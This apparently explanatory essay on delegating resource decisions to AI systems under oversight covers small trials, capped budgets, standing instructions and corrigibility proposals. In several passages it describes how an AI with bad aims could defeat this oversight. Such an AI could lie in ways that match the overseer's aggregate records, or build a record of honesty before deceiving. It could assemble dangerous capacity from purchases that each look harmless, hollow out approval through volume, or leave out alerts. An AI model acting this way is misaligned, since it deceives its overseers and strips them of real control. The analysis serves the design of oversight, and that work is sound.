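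Some AIs might be hostile rather than slightly biased. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A doctor asks an AI how the need for treatment relates to a trait that 60% of patients have. In the worst case, none of the patients with the trait need treatment, but the AI reports that two-thirds of them do, and the doctor treats everyone with the trait. The report matches the doctor's records because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the overall share of patients who need treatment. An overseer who checks an AI's forecasts against industry statistics could miss a lie in the same way.

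The doctor can reduce the possible harm by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. When 25% of patients need treatment and the AI knows only about a trait that 1% have, it can cause at most 1% of patients to get the wrong treatment, but it also can't help more than 1%. If letting the AI decide would do more harm than good on average, a tight limit reduces the expected harm but doesn't make the decision beneficial.

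Herrmann and colleagues similarly conclude that an overseer who would let an AI make every decision needs it to have almost exactly the same values. For one kind of decision, considerable misalignment can be acceptable if the AI is more accurate or can do things the overseer can't. They add that greater abilities also change which decisions an AI faces, since it may have options a person lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation. An AI's success at buying harbor sites is therefore a poor reason to let it run a research program too.

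People don't always delegate when they should. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models superiors who enjoy making decisions and so may keep some they should hand over. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested people's choices in a laboratory. A manager needed one of three projects, and only a worker knew which was best. The two usually wanted the same project, but in one situation they wanted opposite ones. If that situation arises 40% of the time, a manager who delegates freely earns an average of 60 points, and one who first bans the project the worker would abuse earns 70.

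Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory recommends. But many made the decision themselves and relied on workers' messages, which were more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and distorted it when those interests conflicted. An AI that behaved this way would build a long record of honest advice before the one time its overseer needed to doubt it.

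### Small trials that can grow

A real option is a small investment that buys the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger one later. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 20% chance of returning 400. On average it loses 20, so the overseer refuses. A trial costs 5 and shows whether the project would work. The overseer then spends the 100 only if the trial succeeds, for an average gain of 0.2 × 300 − 5, or 55.

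The trial is worth running only if it gives its owner something that latecomers can't get as easily. Otherwise the overseer could wait and watch other people's trials. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) argues that early investments are necessary because later opportunities depend on them and because what a firm learns often depends on what it does.

The gain also depends on stopping when the trial fails. If the overseer goes ahead after half of the failures, the average gain falls from 55 to 15. If the overseer goes ahead after more than about 69% of them, the trial loses money. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) explains why stopping is difficult. A test of whether a battery works underground has a clear result. But while testing the battery, engineers may discover that the mine would be a good place to cool computers. The battery has failed, but nobody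 decided beforehand what would count as failure for the new idea. The more a project changes the available choices, the more it resembles a series of investments that nobody ends rather than an option.

Critics treated this as a matter of managing trials better. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that efficient stopping also has a strategic drawback. A firm that shuts down the battery project on schedule may lose the discovery about cooling. An AI could make the problem worse because it can think of new uses for a failed project much faster than engineers can, so it will usually have an argument for one more trial.

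Experienced investors also struggle to stop. Venture capital firms fund new companies in stages so that they can withdraw, but *Throwing good money after bad* (Guler, 2007) found that political and institutional pressures led them to keep funding failing companies, despite their experience and their incentive to make a profit. The more rounds they completed, the less likely they were to end a failing investment, even though expected returns fell. *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007) found that investors' experience explained differences in how they handled unsuccessful companies but not successful ones, which suggests that signs of failure are harder to read than signs of success.

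A trial should therefore end automatically unless the overseer approves the next stage. The overseer and the AI should agree beforehand on what would count as failure, and someone other than the AI should judge the result. This suits technologies that show early whether they work. Many technologies that develop slowly do badly at first even if they are worth having, so a strict test after one year would reject some of the best.

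### A capped budget

The overseer could also give the AI a fixed sum to spend on resources that the overseer doesn't yet value. This removes the cap on the AI's valuations for a small part of the overseer's spending. With a budget of 1,000, for instance, the overseer might give the AI 50, enough to buy five resources at 10 each. If one is worth 100 and the rest nothing, the overseer gains 50. If all five are worthless, the overseer loses 50, or 5% of the budget. Such a fund also protects unfamiliar projects from the usual routines, as do the separate units that some newspapers set up for digital publishing.

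The AI and its overseer disagree about every purchase from this fund, so the fund also provides evidence of how often the AI is right in such disputes. If the AI records a forecast before each purchase, the overseer can eventually see whether the purchases paid off. For a technology that takes ten years to pay off, this evidence would come late, though a resale price or a rival's offer might give an earlier hint.

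The limit has to apply to total spending. An AI that spends 50 every year will have spent 500 after ten years, which may be far more than the overseer meant to risk. A spending limit also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A harbor site bought for 10 may come with a cleanup bill of 200, and a password that costs almost nothing may give the AI access to a power company's controls. The overseer would need to restrict what the AI may buy as well as how much it may spend.

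### A standing instruction

An overseer who can't judge individual resources can tell the AI to hold set amounts of resources with many uses, such as cash, electricity contracts and land with a grid connection. This is close to Christiano's idea of asking for flexible influence, except that the overseer specifies the types and amounts. The instruction is easy to supervise because the resources are familiar. The overseer doesn't have to know what the electricity will power, and an accountant can check that the contracts exist. But like Christiano's fallback, the instruction does little to help with specialized technologies.

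*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI whose only goal is to keep its principal, the person it works for, able to guide and correct it. The AI would acquire resources only as its principal directs and for the principal's use, and would ask for advice before making irreversible or ambiguous decisions. In one example, the AI considers cutting its own use of resources, because its principal can use unspent resources later but can't recover spent ones. That reasoning favors holding cash over starting to develop a technology.

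But waiting can also do irreversible harm. In another of Potham and Harms' examples, an AI finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door first and tells the owner afterward, because the owner can reopen the door but can't save spoiled food. An AI could use the same reasoning to begin a slow project if the first steps were cheap, the overseer could easily cancel them, and waiting would lose a year. The comparison gets weaker as the project gets more expensive. Potham and Harms set out a research plan, so it remains to be seen whether an AI trained this way would act on its own only when its overseer wanted it to.

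| Arrangement | Who can stop it | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial | The overseer, by not funding the next stage | The project fails a test that the overseer set beforehand |
| Capped budget | The overseer, by freezing the account | The AI's recorded forecasts turn out wrong, or resale prices fall |
| Standing instruction | The overseer, by withdrawing it and selling what the AI holds | An audit finds the wrong assets, or a crisis shows that there were too few |

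### When an AI gathers what its overseer doesn't understand

A main reason to have an overseer is to stop an AI from gathering resources for purposes nobody has examined. The capped budget lets the AI do this on a small scale. An AI with bad aims would also want small trials, its own money, and a stock of cash and electricity, because these help with almost any goal. The overseer therefore can't tell a good AI from a bad one by what it asks for.

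Approval can also become a formality. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. An overseer who receives 200 requests a month and approves 199 has formal authority but little real authority. Each approval may be sensible, because studying a small purchase carefully could cost more than the overseer could lose on it. But the AI still ends up choosing what the overseer owns. Once the overseer needs the AI to run those assets, withdrawing the AI's authority gets harder over time.

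Defenders of wider discretion can reply that caps, reversibility and disclosure limit the loss. This is convincing for a purchase such as a harbor site that costs 10 out of a budget of 1,000. The overseer can afford to lose the money and can resell the site, and if the AI must publish its purchases, other people may notice a problem that the overseer missed.

The reply is much weaker for a resource that is decisive only when there is a lot of it. A network of underground batteries, for example, might cost 500 and be worth 5,000 if it covers a whole region, but nothing if it covers less. An AI with a total budget of 50 can't build it, so the cap prevents the gain along with the harm. If the AI gets 50 every year, it can assemble the network over ten years from purchases that each look harmless, but an AI with bad aims could build something dangerous in the same way. An overseer can't set a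 spending limit that allows the network and rules out the dangerous project without knowing what the AI is building.

Reversibility fails too, because the overseer can sell the first few batteries but can't easily switch off a network that the region depends on. Disclosure works better, since a list of purchases is easy to publish at any scale. But rivals can also read the list, and disclosure helps only if some reader works out what the purchases add up to.

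Limited discretion can still save time on such a project. In the opening case, the overseer hesitated for three years, so the AI finished in year eight, while its competitor finished in year five. Suppose the first three of the technology's five years of work consist of design, testing and permits, which cost 5% of the total. An AI with a capped budget could do that work while the overseer was still undecided. If the overseer approved the rest in year three, the AI would finish in year five, at the same time as its competitor, and the overseer would still have decided whether to spend the other 95%. This works only if the cheap stages come first, and the AI matches its competitor only if the overseer recognizes the technology's value by year three.

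### Tools that watch for strategic developments

An AI that decides only what to bring to an overseer's attention, with no authority to buy anything, could help them meet that deadline more often. It might monitor patents, permits, job advertisements and requests for grid connections for signs that a rival is building something important. On the earlier cost curve, starting a six-year project one year late instead of three reduces the extra cost of catching up from 24 to 4.8.

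The tool's main practical problem would be false alarms. If it follows 1,000 developments, 10 of them decisive, it might flag 8 of those 10 and 5% of the others. The overseer would then receive about 58 alerts, about 50 of them mistaken, and reviewing them at one week each would take more than a year. Giving the AI a small budget for quick checks would help, and is one way to combine such a tool with limited discretion.

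The AI that Potham and Harms propose would do some of this in conversation, since it would volunteer its uncertainties and possible flaws. When someone asks it to maximize a company's profits, it first asks over what period. To answer, the overseer has to decide whether a payoff in year ten counts. Polaroid's and Smith Corona's managers would have benefited more from being asked whether their customers would still want film or typewriters.

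A tool that buys nothing still has some influence, because it chooses what the overseer sees. An AI with bad aims could leave out developments it didn't want anyone to stop, and an overseer can't easily notice a missing alert. Running tools from several developers and comparing their alerts would expose some omissions, but not those that all the tools share.
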